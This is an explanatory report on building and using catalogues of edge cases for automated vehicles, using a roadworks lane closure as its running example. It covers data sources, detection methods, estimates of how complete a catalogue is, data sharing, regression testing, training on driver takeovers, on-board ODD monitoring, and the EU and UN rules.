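A takeover supplies one concrete scenario, so engineers have to get the ranges from other sources, such as recordings of other roadworks, the rules for road markings or their own judgement. They can also deliberately extend a range. In an example from Rahmani and colleagues, vehicles ahead brake at up to 4.6 metres per second squared in the recordings, but a tester might go up to 6. Extending several ranges at once can produce situations that don't exist, such as a junction with the dimensions and speed limit of a motorway.

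StreetWise reduces this problem by estimating how parameters vary together, but that takes many sightings. De Gelder and colleagues grade each category of scenario from 1 to 5. A level 2 category has a description and at least one video. At level 3, software detects the scenario automatically, and useful statistics are available only at levels 4 and 5. The lane closure, with two sightings, would be at level 2.

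Several ASAM file formats store the different parts of a catalogue entry. OpenLABEL holds annotations, such as scene tags and a box around each cone in the video. OpenSCENARIO describes how the vehicles and people in a test move, in a form that a simulator can run. OpenDRIVE describes the road itself, including both sets of lines. The OpenDRIVE file matters most for the lane closure because the difficulty comes from the lane markings rather than anyone's movements.

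OpenODD describes the operating conditions. According to ASAM, an engineer can write them as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format, and convert one into the other. The standard also covers the "current operational domain", the conditions around a vehicle at a given moment. An analyst could compare these conditions with the declared ODD at each takeover, which California's old reports never allowed. ASAM began the project in August 2022 and planned the release for April 2025, so older collections had to describe ODDs in their own ways.

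### Where the entries come from

Takeovers are one of four main sources of edge cases.

| Source | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers and crashes | Situations that defeated, or worried, somebody on a real road | Missed takeovers without a crash, and places where drivers avoid the system |
| Automatic detection | Unusual moments in more data than people could watch | Familiar things in a misleading combination |
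| Expert hazard analysis | Situations that no car has met yet | Anything the experts did not think of |
| Generated scenarios | Variants close to the point of failure | Whatever the simulator cannot represent |

Rahmani and colleagues group data-driven methods by the part of the vehicle they concern. Perception-related methods look for unusual sensor data. One kind uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A network trained on ordinary roads should reconstruct a strange object badly, so a large error serves as a warning. Rahmani and colleagues point out that nobody has proved strange objects always cause larger errors.

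Other methods use the scores a network gives to each possible label. The energy of an image is

E = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₖ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the scores for the k labels. If a network gives an object scores of 9 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "cone", the energy is about −9.0. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, it is about −2.7. The higher energy suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data.

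Both methods would probably miss the lane closure, because white lines, yellow lines and cones are each familiar. Unusual data can also be harmless, such as a strange object far from the road. Large language models and vision-language models are more promising because they can assess what the elements of a scene mean together. Rahmani and colleagues describe how Elhafsi and colleagues converted a robot's observations into text and used a language model to look for misleading scenes, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights or a stop sign on a billboard.

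Trajectory-related methods analyse movement instead. Some use time-to-collision, and others use the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking available. For the lane closure, the car would have needed to brake at 6.2 metres per second squared to stop before the cones. If it can brake at 8 on a dry road, the number is 0.77, which is high enough to justify reviewing the case. But a program can calculate this only if the recorded data include the cones. Other methods estimate how often each parameter value occurs and select the extremes, or cluster whole trajectories and select those that fit no cluster.

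Good detection scores do not mean that the detected cases are difficult for a car. To check this, Sonntag and colleagues had 21 experts rate how unusual and how relevant their detected cases were, compared with ordinary driving. Rahmani and colleagues would prefer to run the cases in simulation with the driving software in control, which would test difficulty more directly.

Expert analysis starts from knowledge and needs much less data. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Kalisvaart and colleagues include in their workshop report, engineers treat safety as a control problem. They list the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls the vehicle, identify control actions that would be unsafe in some context, and then look for causes. "Follow the lane" is an unsafe action if the lane leads into a closure, and one possible cause is that the old lines are brighter than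 the new ones. Experts could therefore have written the lane-closure entry before any car drove into the cones. Rahmani and colleagues mention unusual markings at roadworks as something expert knowledge can supply. The takeover adds evidence that a real system cannot handle the situation, which helps engineers choose among the thousands of situations experts could invent.

Some of the cases experts invent are physically impossible. One in the review combines heavy rain, a curve with a radius of at most 100 metres, a speed of at least 100 km/h, dense traffic and braking ahead. A car in that curve would need a sideways acceleration of at least 7.7 metres per second squared, which is more than tyres can usually provide on a wet road. Unless the curve is steeply banked, the car would slide off the road before it had to respond to the traffic ahead. For this reason, Rahmani and colleagues recommend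 checking expert-made cases against real data.

Most of the newest work is on generating scenarios. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a traffic scene remains, and engineers can steer them towards dangerous scenes. A system called LD-Scene adds a language model so that users can request scenarios in words. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, vary road geometry, weather and perception errors as well as the behaviour of other road users. This breadth is useful because a generator that varies only how vehicles move will never produce contradictory lane lines. The main weakness is still realism. A generator can always make another driver aggressive enough to cause a crash, but such a scenario reveals little about the car under test.

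### Real collections and their sources

| Collection | Size | Access | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool (UK) | More than 270,000 scenarios | Organisations that sign up; credits for contributors | Hazard analysis, crash records, insurance claims and members' submissions |
| StreetWise (Netherlands) | Dozens of automatically detected scenario categories | Web interface and software interface | Continuous recordings of everyday driving |
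| SAKURA (Japan) | 58 functional scenarios for vehicles and 8 for pedestrians | Intended for developers of automated driving | Instrumented vehicles and fixed cameras |
| VVM criticality analysis (Germany) | More than 12,000 analysed crashes | Research project | GIDAS, a database of investigated crashes |

The collections count different things, so their sizes are not comparable. Seventeen logical scenarios as detailed as the lane closure would produce about 270,000 concrete ones, so a large collection could in principle represent very few situations.

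Safety Pool calls itself the largest public library of scenarios for testing automated vehicles. *Facilities and Equipment*, a web page from the research group that hosts it at WMG, University of Warwick, states that over 150 organisations have signed up and that British regulators will use the library to approve automated vehicles. The first scenarios came from expert knowledge and data, according to eeNews Europe's *World's largest public database launched for testing driverless cars*.

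SAKURA, a Japanese project that works with the country's car makers, proposed ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety assessment (SAKURA Project, 2021). Zlocki, Konig and colleagues (2022) compared braking and cut-ins in SAKURA's motorway data with those in drone recordings from Germany. Kitajima, who works on the project's database, reports that SAKURA planned to finish the database by the end of the 2025 fiscal year and is preparing urban scenarios for Japan's automated transport services.

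The VVM project looked for "criticality phenomena", factors that make a situation more dangerous, such as a blocked view. About 55% of the crashes it analysed had between four and seven such factors. In this approach, edge cases are unusual combinations of factors, though some engineers call a combination a "corner case" and reserve "edge case" for a single extreme value. However, the crashes involved human drivers. Participants at the workshop that Kalisvaart and colleagues recorded warned that automated vehicles may have different edge cases, so a list of what endangers human drivers is only a partial guide.

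None of the four appears to use takeovers as a regular source. Safety Pool's members could submit scenarios based on them, and StreetWise would capture the traffic around any takeover that happened during a recorded drive. But a lane closure with contradictory road markings fits such collections poorly. Kalisvaart (2021) observed in *Introducing edge cases* that scenario databases mostly covered interactions between road users. The workshop also named automated vehicles in traffic as the obvious missing source.

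The catalogues that include takeovers belong to companies. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with safety data, each at a different developer of automated driving. Their companies record disengagements in customers' cars and interventions by safety drivers, and some can remotely set their cars to collect data on a particular situation, such as overtaking in a tunnel. The closest public collection is the 749 labelled takeovers in ADAS-TO, but it is not yet a catalogue because it has labels for what is visible but no tested triggering conditions or exposure data.

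### How much is missing

A catalogue with 500 events may be nearly complete or barely started. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a way to tell:

P(next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of recorded events and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a company has sorted 500 events into types and 60 of those types appear only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 60/500, or 12%.

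The reasoning is simple. Pick any of the 500 events and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new if no other event was of the same type, which is true of exactly 60 of them. If 25 types have two sightings each, the usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(60 − 60²/500 + 2 × 25) / 500

or about 8% to 16%. If the company recorded the 500 events over 200,000 km, it should expect an event every 400 km and a new type roughly every 3,300 km.

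The estimate rests on assumptions that takeover data often violate:

- The events must be independent. If three cars swerve at the same cones on one evening and the analyst counts three sightings, a type that should count as seen once no longer does, and the catalogue looks more complete than it is.
- Future driving must resemble past driving. A software update, a new city or the first snow can make the 12% irrelevant.
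- The analyst must define types consistently. Splitting the lane closure into separate types for dusk, night and rain creates more single sightings, and merging all roadworks into one type removes them.

The estimate also leaves out missed takeovers that aren't recorded, even if they are common. A 12% chance of a new type doesn't mean a 12% chance of danger, since the new type may be trivial.

De Gelder and colleagues argue that rare situations form a heavy tail, with very many types, each extremely rare. Even after millions of kilometres, it is not unusual to meet a new scenario. The two cases below use invented numbers to show why this matters. In both, a fleet meets a rare situation once every 1,000 km.

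| | Few types | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 1,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once per 10,000 km | Once per million km |
| Types seen after 100,000 km | 10 | About 95 |
| Chance that the next rare situation is new | Almost 0% | About 90% |

If engineers repaired every type they had seen, the fleet with few types would have almost no rare failures left, while the fleet with the heavy tail would still have 90% of them. After a million kilometres, the heavy-tail fleet would still have 37%. Both fleets have the same number of rare situations, but they differ in how many types have been seen only once. Almost every type in the heavy-tail fleet's catalogue would have been seen only once, while the other fleet would have seen each type about ten times.

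The argument is convincing for scenes, but it may understate how much repairs can achieve. Better judgement about which lines to follow, for example, could help at hundreds of closures that no car has encountered. A catalogue organised by functional insufficiency (as defined in ISO 21448) should therefore have a shorter tail than one organised by how the road looked. How much shorter is unknown and probably depends on the software.

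StreetWise measures coverage differently, by checking how much of an ODD or a set of recordings its scenarios account for. De Gelder and colleagues report that the score can reach 100% with some choices of tags. The measure helps find gaps in a known list, but it can't reveal a situation that nobody created a tag for. The Good–Turing estimate at least indicates that such situations are still appearing.

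### Why companies keep their cases, and how they might share them

A heavy tail is a strong reason to pool data. De Gelder and colleagues consider it practically impossible for one organisation to cover an ODD that spans several countries. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including an engineer who thought it "crazy" how many automated cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Yet none of the 12 reported using outside safety-critical data to design their vehicles.

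The interviewees worried more about what competitors could learn from shared data than about privacy, because companies can already blur faces. Safety-critical data can reveal how a company defines danger, how its machine learning works, where its cars fail and who might be liable. One interviewee's team looked for people lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, and a competitor who saw the labels could copy the idea. Labelling is also expensive, and another interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to do it. The twelve interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts and can't represent the whole industry, but their explanation fits how little companies publish.

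TNO proposes sharing scenarios instead of recordings. De Gelder and colleagues argue that a scenario describes only the traffic situation and contains nothing confidential about the car that recorded it. This argument is plausible for StreetWise, which collects everyday driving, so including a scenario does not imply that anything went wrong. The argument is less convincing for a catalogue of takeovers, where every entry suggests that somebody's system had trouble. Participants in the 2021 workshop wanted a public database of edge cases that kept each vehicle model's weaknesses confidential, which would require removing contributors' names.

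The location may also have to be removed, since only one company might be testing on that motorway. Without it, though, nobody can tell whether two companies have reported the same cones. A trusted intermediary could keep the locations private, merge the duplicates and publish only the scenario and the number of independent sightings. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest universities for a role like this. They also point to aviation, where competing airlines report incidents under rules that avoid punishing the person who reports.

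Other proposals keep the data in separate databases. SUNRISE, a European project, set out to build a layer for searching several scenario databases at once. SYNERGIES, another European project, addresses databases that are too fragmented to work together. It has a budget of about €18.6 million, and its partners include BMW, Renault, Stellantis and Toyota. *Projects and initiatives*, from WMG at the University of Warwick, lists SYNERGIES among the group's work. Searching several databases is simpler than merging their statistics. De Gelder and colleagues warn that combining data from different sources gives wrong frequencies unless analysts correct for how each source was collected.

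Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Safety Pool members earn credits for each scenario they submit, depending on how valid and distinctive it is, and spend them on access to other scenarios. Rewarding distinctive scenarios is a sensible way to fill a library, but it makes the library unsuitable for a Good–Turing estimate. Companies have little reason to submit another example of a familiar problem, so types that are common on the road would appear only once, and the estimate would understate how complete the catalogue is.

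In federated learning, each company trains a common model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. One interviewee working on this described it as a way to benefit from other companies' data without seeing it. Rahmani and colleagues caution that some edge cases are so specific to a region that other participants would gain little from them. If it works, federated learning could make many cars better at handling roadworks, but it would not produce a catalogue entry that a regulator could read or another company could test.

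## How catalogues are used and what they do for safety

A catalogue entry can make vehicles safer only if somebody acts on it. For example, if an entry describes a lane closure where old white lines lead into a row of cones, engineers can test each new software version on that closure or use it to train the driving software. The company can also keep its cars away from such closures, improve the cars' ability to recognise them, or arrange for the road authority to warn the cars.

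### Testing new software on old cases

In a regression test, engineers run a new software version on cases an earlier version has faced, to check whether old faults have come back or anything that worked before has broken. For the lane closure, a simulator would run the entry's concrete scenarios with both versions and flag every one that the old version passed and the new one fails.

Engineers without recordings can build such tests from written accounts. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Txt2Sce*, started with 387 crash reports that California published between 2019 and April 2024, all involving automated vehicles. They turned these into simulator tests in three steps:

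1. They removed rear-end collisions, which left 180 reports. DeepSeek, a language model, then extracted the road users, their positions and the order of their actions.
2. They grouped similar crashes, dropped the simplest and kept 33. The language model helped write each one as an OpenSCENARIO file, set on a suitable road from a digital map.
3. A program split each file into blocks, such as the weather or another car's manoeuvre, and varied them. It then reassembled the blocks into a tree in which each scenario adds one block to its parent.

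If block *i* has Mᵢ variants, a full tree contains M₁ + M₁M₂ + M₁M₂M₃ + … scenarios. For example, five blocks with two variants each give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 scenarios. The 33 crashes produced 4,373 scenarios this way. Ji and colleagues discarded many near-duplicates and ran the remaining 1,832 on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

The tree helps isolate a triggering condition. If Autoware handles a scene with one other car but fails when a second is added, the second car is the obvious first thing to investigate.

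| Unexpected behaviour | Count |
|---|---|
| Abrupt or unnatural motion | 1,143 |
| Not reaching the destination properly | 223 |
| Failing to start | 185 |
| Collision | 179 |
| Misinterpreting a signal or obstacle | 58 |

The total of 1,788 overstates the problem. Ji and colleagues set the limit for smooth turning at 10 degrees per second, averaged over a second. A car that takes six seconds to make a right-angle turn averages 15 degrees per second, so normal turns may be among the 1,143 cases counted as abrupt motion.

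About 62% of the collisions happened in scenarios with two other road users, although scenarios with one were about twice as common. The weather figure is harder to interpret. Some 74% of the collisions happened in rain or fog, but if the scenarios were evenly divided between sun, rain and fog, two thirds would happen in rain or fog even if the weather made no difference.

Ji and colleagues traced several failures to defects in Autoware's code or design. In one, two parts of the planning software used different identifiers for the same route, and the car waited forever for them to match. In another, Autoware applied heavy throttle and sharp steering together on a slippery road, so the front wheels slipped and the car did not move. In a third, some programs started in the wrong order, a defect an engineer could have found without any crash reports.

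The method still needs manual work. The language model got 88% of road users' positions and 90% of their action sequences right, and the researchers corrected the rest by hand. Even then, the timing in 2 of the 33 starting scenarios did not match the reports. Txt2Sce also rejects reports that lack essential details, so it would be of little use for most of California's old disengagement reports, which use stock phrases.

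### Training on takeovers

Takeovers can also serve as training data. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path, and it is usually trained to imitate human drivers. The simplest approach is to train the model to imitate the recording of a takeover. But the recording includes the seconds before the driver acted, when the car may have been doing the wrong thing, and the driver may have acted late or for no good reason.

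*TakeAD* (2025) describes a two-stage approach. The model first imitates an expert's takeovers and then goes through a second round of training that brings its choices closer to the expert's preferences. Those takeovers came from a simulator. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, instead used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each recorded for 30 seconds before and after the driver intervened. They tried to correct for the drivers' imperfect timing:

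1. They shifted the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, to create examples of a prompt response.
2. They added the model's own 32 planned paths and random variations of them, in case the takeover had been unnecessary or the shifted correction did not fit the road.
3. They trained a second network to score all these paths. It learned to favour paths close to human driving and to mark down what the car had done in the six seconds before a takeover.
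4. Within those six seconds, they replaced the recorded path with the best-scoring alternative if the alternative was clearly better. This happened about a third of the time.
5. They retrained only the planning part of the driving model on the result.

To test the model, they rebuilt other takeover scenes as simulations and let it drive. The table converts their published percentages into the number of cases each version handled successfully.

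| Situation | Cases | Original model | Direct imitation | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |

The corrected training used data that the fleet had already collected and raised the success rate from 71% to 82%. In one case, the original model braked too weakly for a pedestrian and hit them, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder and stopped.

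The results of direct imitation show why engineers should compare versions case by case. The model trained this way handled 26 more cases overall than the original, but it failed in at least five cut-ins that the original had managed. A company that looked only at the overall score would have released a model that was worse at cut-ins.

Drivers take over for different reasons, but the training method treats every takeover as evidence against the driving that came before it, even when the driver was merely impatient. The scoring network still learns from such cases that the car did something undesirable, although the model's own plans provide an alternative. Asking drivers for their reasons, as in the Porsche study, would let engineers remove some of these cases before training.

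The success rate may also miss some failures. Navigation accounted for 36% of the raw takeovers, for instance when the car did not follow the route into a right turn. Ren and colleagues name only checks for collisions and valid output, so a car that safely missed its turn could apparently still pass.

### Recognising the boundary while driving

Until engineers have repaired a fault, the company can narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo, for example, tightened its weather limits after its cars failed to stop for flooded lanes. A catalogue with ODD tags makes this easier, because engineers can search it for the conditions that unrepaired faults share. To stay within the narrower ODD, the car needs an on-board monitor that recognises the ODD's limits.

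The simplest kind of monitor compares measured conditions with the declared limits, such as a maximum rainfall. Another kind, which Rahmani and colleagues call online detection, looks for unusual sensor data or movements while the car is driving. When the monitor detects a limit, the car can slow down, stop or request a takeover, as Super Cruise did in the MIT study.

Rahmani and colleagues point out that a monitor's false detections cause unnecessary interventions, which are uncomfortable and disturb traffic, while missed detections can lead to abrupt reactions or safety-critical failures. False alarms also contaminate the takeover data, because an analyst may mistake an unnecessary request for evidence of a real limit.

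A car may also recognise a hazard too late for the driver to take over. If a car travelling at 110 km/h recognises cones from 150 metres away, it will reach them in about five seconds, but the driver may need ten. Better software may recognise the cones from somewhat farther away, but a warning from the road authority can reach the car several kilometres earlier.

TM4CAD, a research project for European road authorities, worked out what information vehicle developers, traffic managers and road crews need from one another. It covered Level 3 and 4 vehicles on motorways in dissolving traffic jams, bad weather and roadworks. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) deals with how to put this into practice. A car would receive the values of ODD attributes, such as visibility further along the road, from outside sources as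 well as its own sensors. It would then compare them with its own limits, so the road authority would not need to know what each model can handle.

A catalogue could improve these warnings by showing which details matter. An ordinary closure notice gives the location and the closed lane, but the lane-closure entry suggests that the notice should also mention old markings still visible on the road.

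TM4CAD checked its priorities in a survey and in workshops with vehicle manufacturers and road authorities. This is good evidence of what they want to know, but it does not show that the warnings prevent failures. Waymo's experience is a reason for caution, because its cars entered closed lanes again after the company had improved its checks for planned closures.

### What EU and UN rules require

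European law already requires manufacturers to work with edge cases. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, or that park themselves. It distinguishes three kinds of scenario:

- Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, uncritical situations within the ODD.
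- Critical scenarios involve edge cases and operational insufficiencies. Examples include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera, so the cause can be quite ordinary.
- Failure scenarios involve a broken component.

The manufacturer has to document the ODD, how it selected the scenarios and what the vehicle does when conditions would exceed the ODD. After approval, it must keep collecting data on safety in service and report relevant data to the authorities. The manufacturer doesn't have to keep a catalogue in any particular format, but would find it hard to meet these requirements without something similar.

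Takeovers will contribute little to the reports on these vehicles, because a vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only when stationary, and remote operators are not allowed to drive. The evidence has to come from other signals, such as requests for remote help.

The Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle could be no riskier than a manually driven one on average and still have a severe weakness in a rare situation, which is a good reason to require scenario tests as well.

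The rules for different kinds of vehicle are at different stages:

| Rule | Vehicles | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in the uses above | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Cars with Level 2 driver assistance | In force since September 2024 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Not yet in force |

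The March amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mainly concerns self-parking cars. Manufacturers can now have these approved without a limit on numbers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Other fully automated vehicles still have a small-series limit, which Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, gives as 1,500 registrations per type per year.

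UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers the cars involved in many of the takeovers that researchers study. It has separate parts on validating the system before approval and monitoring its operation afterwards.

News reports on UN Regulation 185 have been somewhat confusing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the rules in June. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) then gave the member countries of the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) accordingly gives January as the effective date.

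The UN forum also prepared a parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation 26. According to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a manufacturer must test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also present a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicle goes on sale.

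Experts are still working on the details. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements in UN Regulation 185 without matching assessment instructions, and instructions without a matching requirement. Another British paper raised questions about what a vehicle should record after it leaves its ODD. The answers will affect whether authorities can use these records to locate the ODD's actual boundary.

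In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 2027. Work zones are among the proposed topics.

### Repaired cases and fewer crashes

There is good evidence that engineers can repair listed cases. Ren and colleagues raised the number of simulated takeover scenes that their model handled from 416 to 479, and Ji and colleagues found defects that a programmer could fix. Neither group measured crashes on real roads. A repair reduces crashes only if it also works outside the simulator, applies to a situation that occurs often enough to matter, and does not cause harm elsewhere.

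Even the first of these conditions is expensive to prove. If a car fails in a share p of its encounters with some situation, the chance that it passes n independent encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a fleet needs enough clean encounters to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Under an approximation called the rule of three, a fleet needs about 600 encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. If one failure occurs, it needs about 950 encounters in total.

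The lane closure from the catalogue example occurred about 0.002 times per hour of driving, so 600 encounters would take 300,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need more than five weeks. The encounters must also be independent, so 600 passes of the same cones would not be enough. Strictly speaking, a software update that changes how the car handles closures restarts the count.

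Simulation can produce 600 encounters much faster, but the result then applies to the simulator. Also, 1 in 200 is not a very demanding standard when road workers may be standing behind the cones.

It is harder still to prove that a catalogue reduces crashes overall. Suppose a fleet's injury crash rate is r₁ before a set of repairs and r₂ afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs to drive roughly this distance in each period:

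distance = 7.84 · (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

If a fleet started with 0.18 injury crashes per million miles (an invented rate), detecting a 10% reduction would take about 8 billion miles before the repairs and another 8 billion after them. Detecting a 50% reduction would take about 260 million miles in each period. Most catalogue entries probably account for far less than 10% of crashes, so crash statistics can't show whether repairing any one of them helped.

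Companies also introduce new sensors and move to new cities while they repair listed cases, so a comparison over time would not isolate the effect of the repairs. For the same reason, Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence about its whole approach to safety but does not show how much its catalogue of difficult cases contributed. In a fairer test, a company would install a repair in a random half of its fleet first and compare the two halves over the same weeks.

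Near-misses could make such a test more practical because they are much more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper on near-miss indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time-to-collision with 0.83. These indicators are useful for detecting danger, but they may not show the effect of every repair equally well. For example, a car that follows the wrong lines into an empty closure might never come close to another vehicle.

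### Tuning, side effects and simulators

A common objection to catalogues is that engineers will tune the software to the listed cases. A car might learn to handle one arrangement of cones but fail when the cones are ten metres further on. Testers can make such tuning harder by drawing new values from the ranges in a logical scenario and by setting aside cases that the developers never see. The set-aside cases become a weaker check the more they are used. Ren and colleagues tested on takeovers they had not trained on, but they also compared training settings on the same benchmark, where one setting scored 81% and another 79%. If they used these scores to choose a setting, the final score is probably a little too high.

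Regulators can run their own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance for the UN rules covers confirmatory tests, which check a manufacturer's results. These tests would be most useful if the manufacturer did not know the exact scenarios in advance. They would not help with situations that nobody has listed, so an incomplete catalogue remains a problem even when manufacturers do not tune their systems to it.

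A repair can also introduce new faults, as direct imitation did for cut-ins. Ren and colleagues limited this risk by changing the training examples only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when an alternative was clearly better. When they removed these restrictions, they replaced 78% of the examples in those seconds instead of 34%, and the success rate fell by two percentage points. But all of their driving tests came from takeovers, so the results do not show whether ordinary driving got worse.

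Suppose a car meets a certain kind of closure once every 10,000 km and fails at one in ten of them, so it fails once every 100,000 km. A repair removes this fault but makes the car worse at handling cut-ins, which it meets every 5 km. If both failures are equally harmful, the repair is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than one failure per 20,000 cut-ins. Fortunately, ordinary driving is much cheaper to test than rare situations.

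By the rule of three, the fleet would need 60,000 cut-ins without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 20,000, and it would meet that many in 300,000 km. Showing that the car now fails at fewer than 1 in 200 of the closures would take 6 million km. A company that tests only the closures, the repaired case, therefore omits the test that needs less driving.

The hardest objection to answer is that the simulators are not realistic enough. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths and could not react to the car. As with replayed takeovers, this can produce rear-end collisions that would not happen on the road. Simulated tests can also be too easy, because no other driver will make a new mistake when the car does something odd. Autoware's failure to start on a slippery road depended partly on how CARLA represents tyres.

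The best way to check a simulator is to test the same scenario on a track, because engineers can then measure the simulator's error and correct it. That is feasible for a few dozen scenarios but not for thousands. An uncorrected simulator can still be useful for comparing two software versions if its errors affect both equally, but this is not guaranteed. For example, if it draws the old white lines at a lane closure too faintly, both versions may follow the temporary yellow lines in simulation, and a version that would still follow the white lines on a real road will pass the test.
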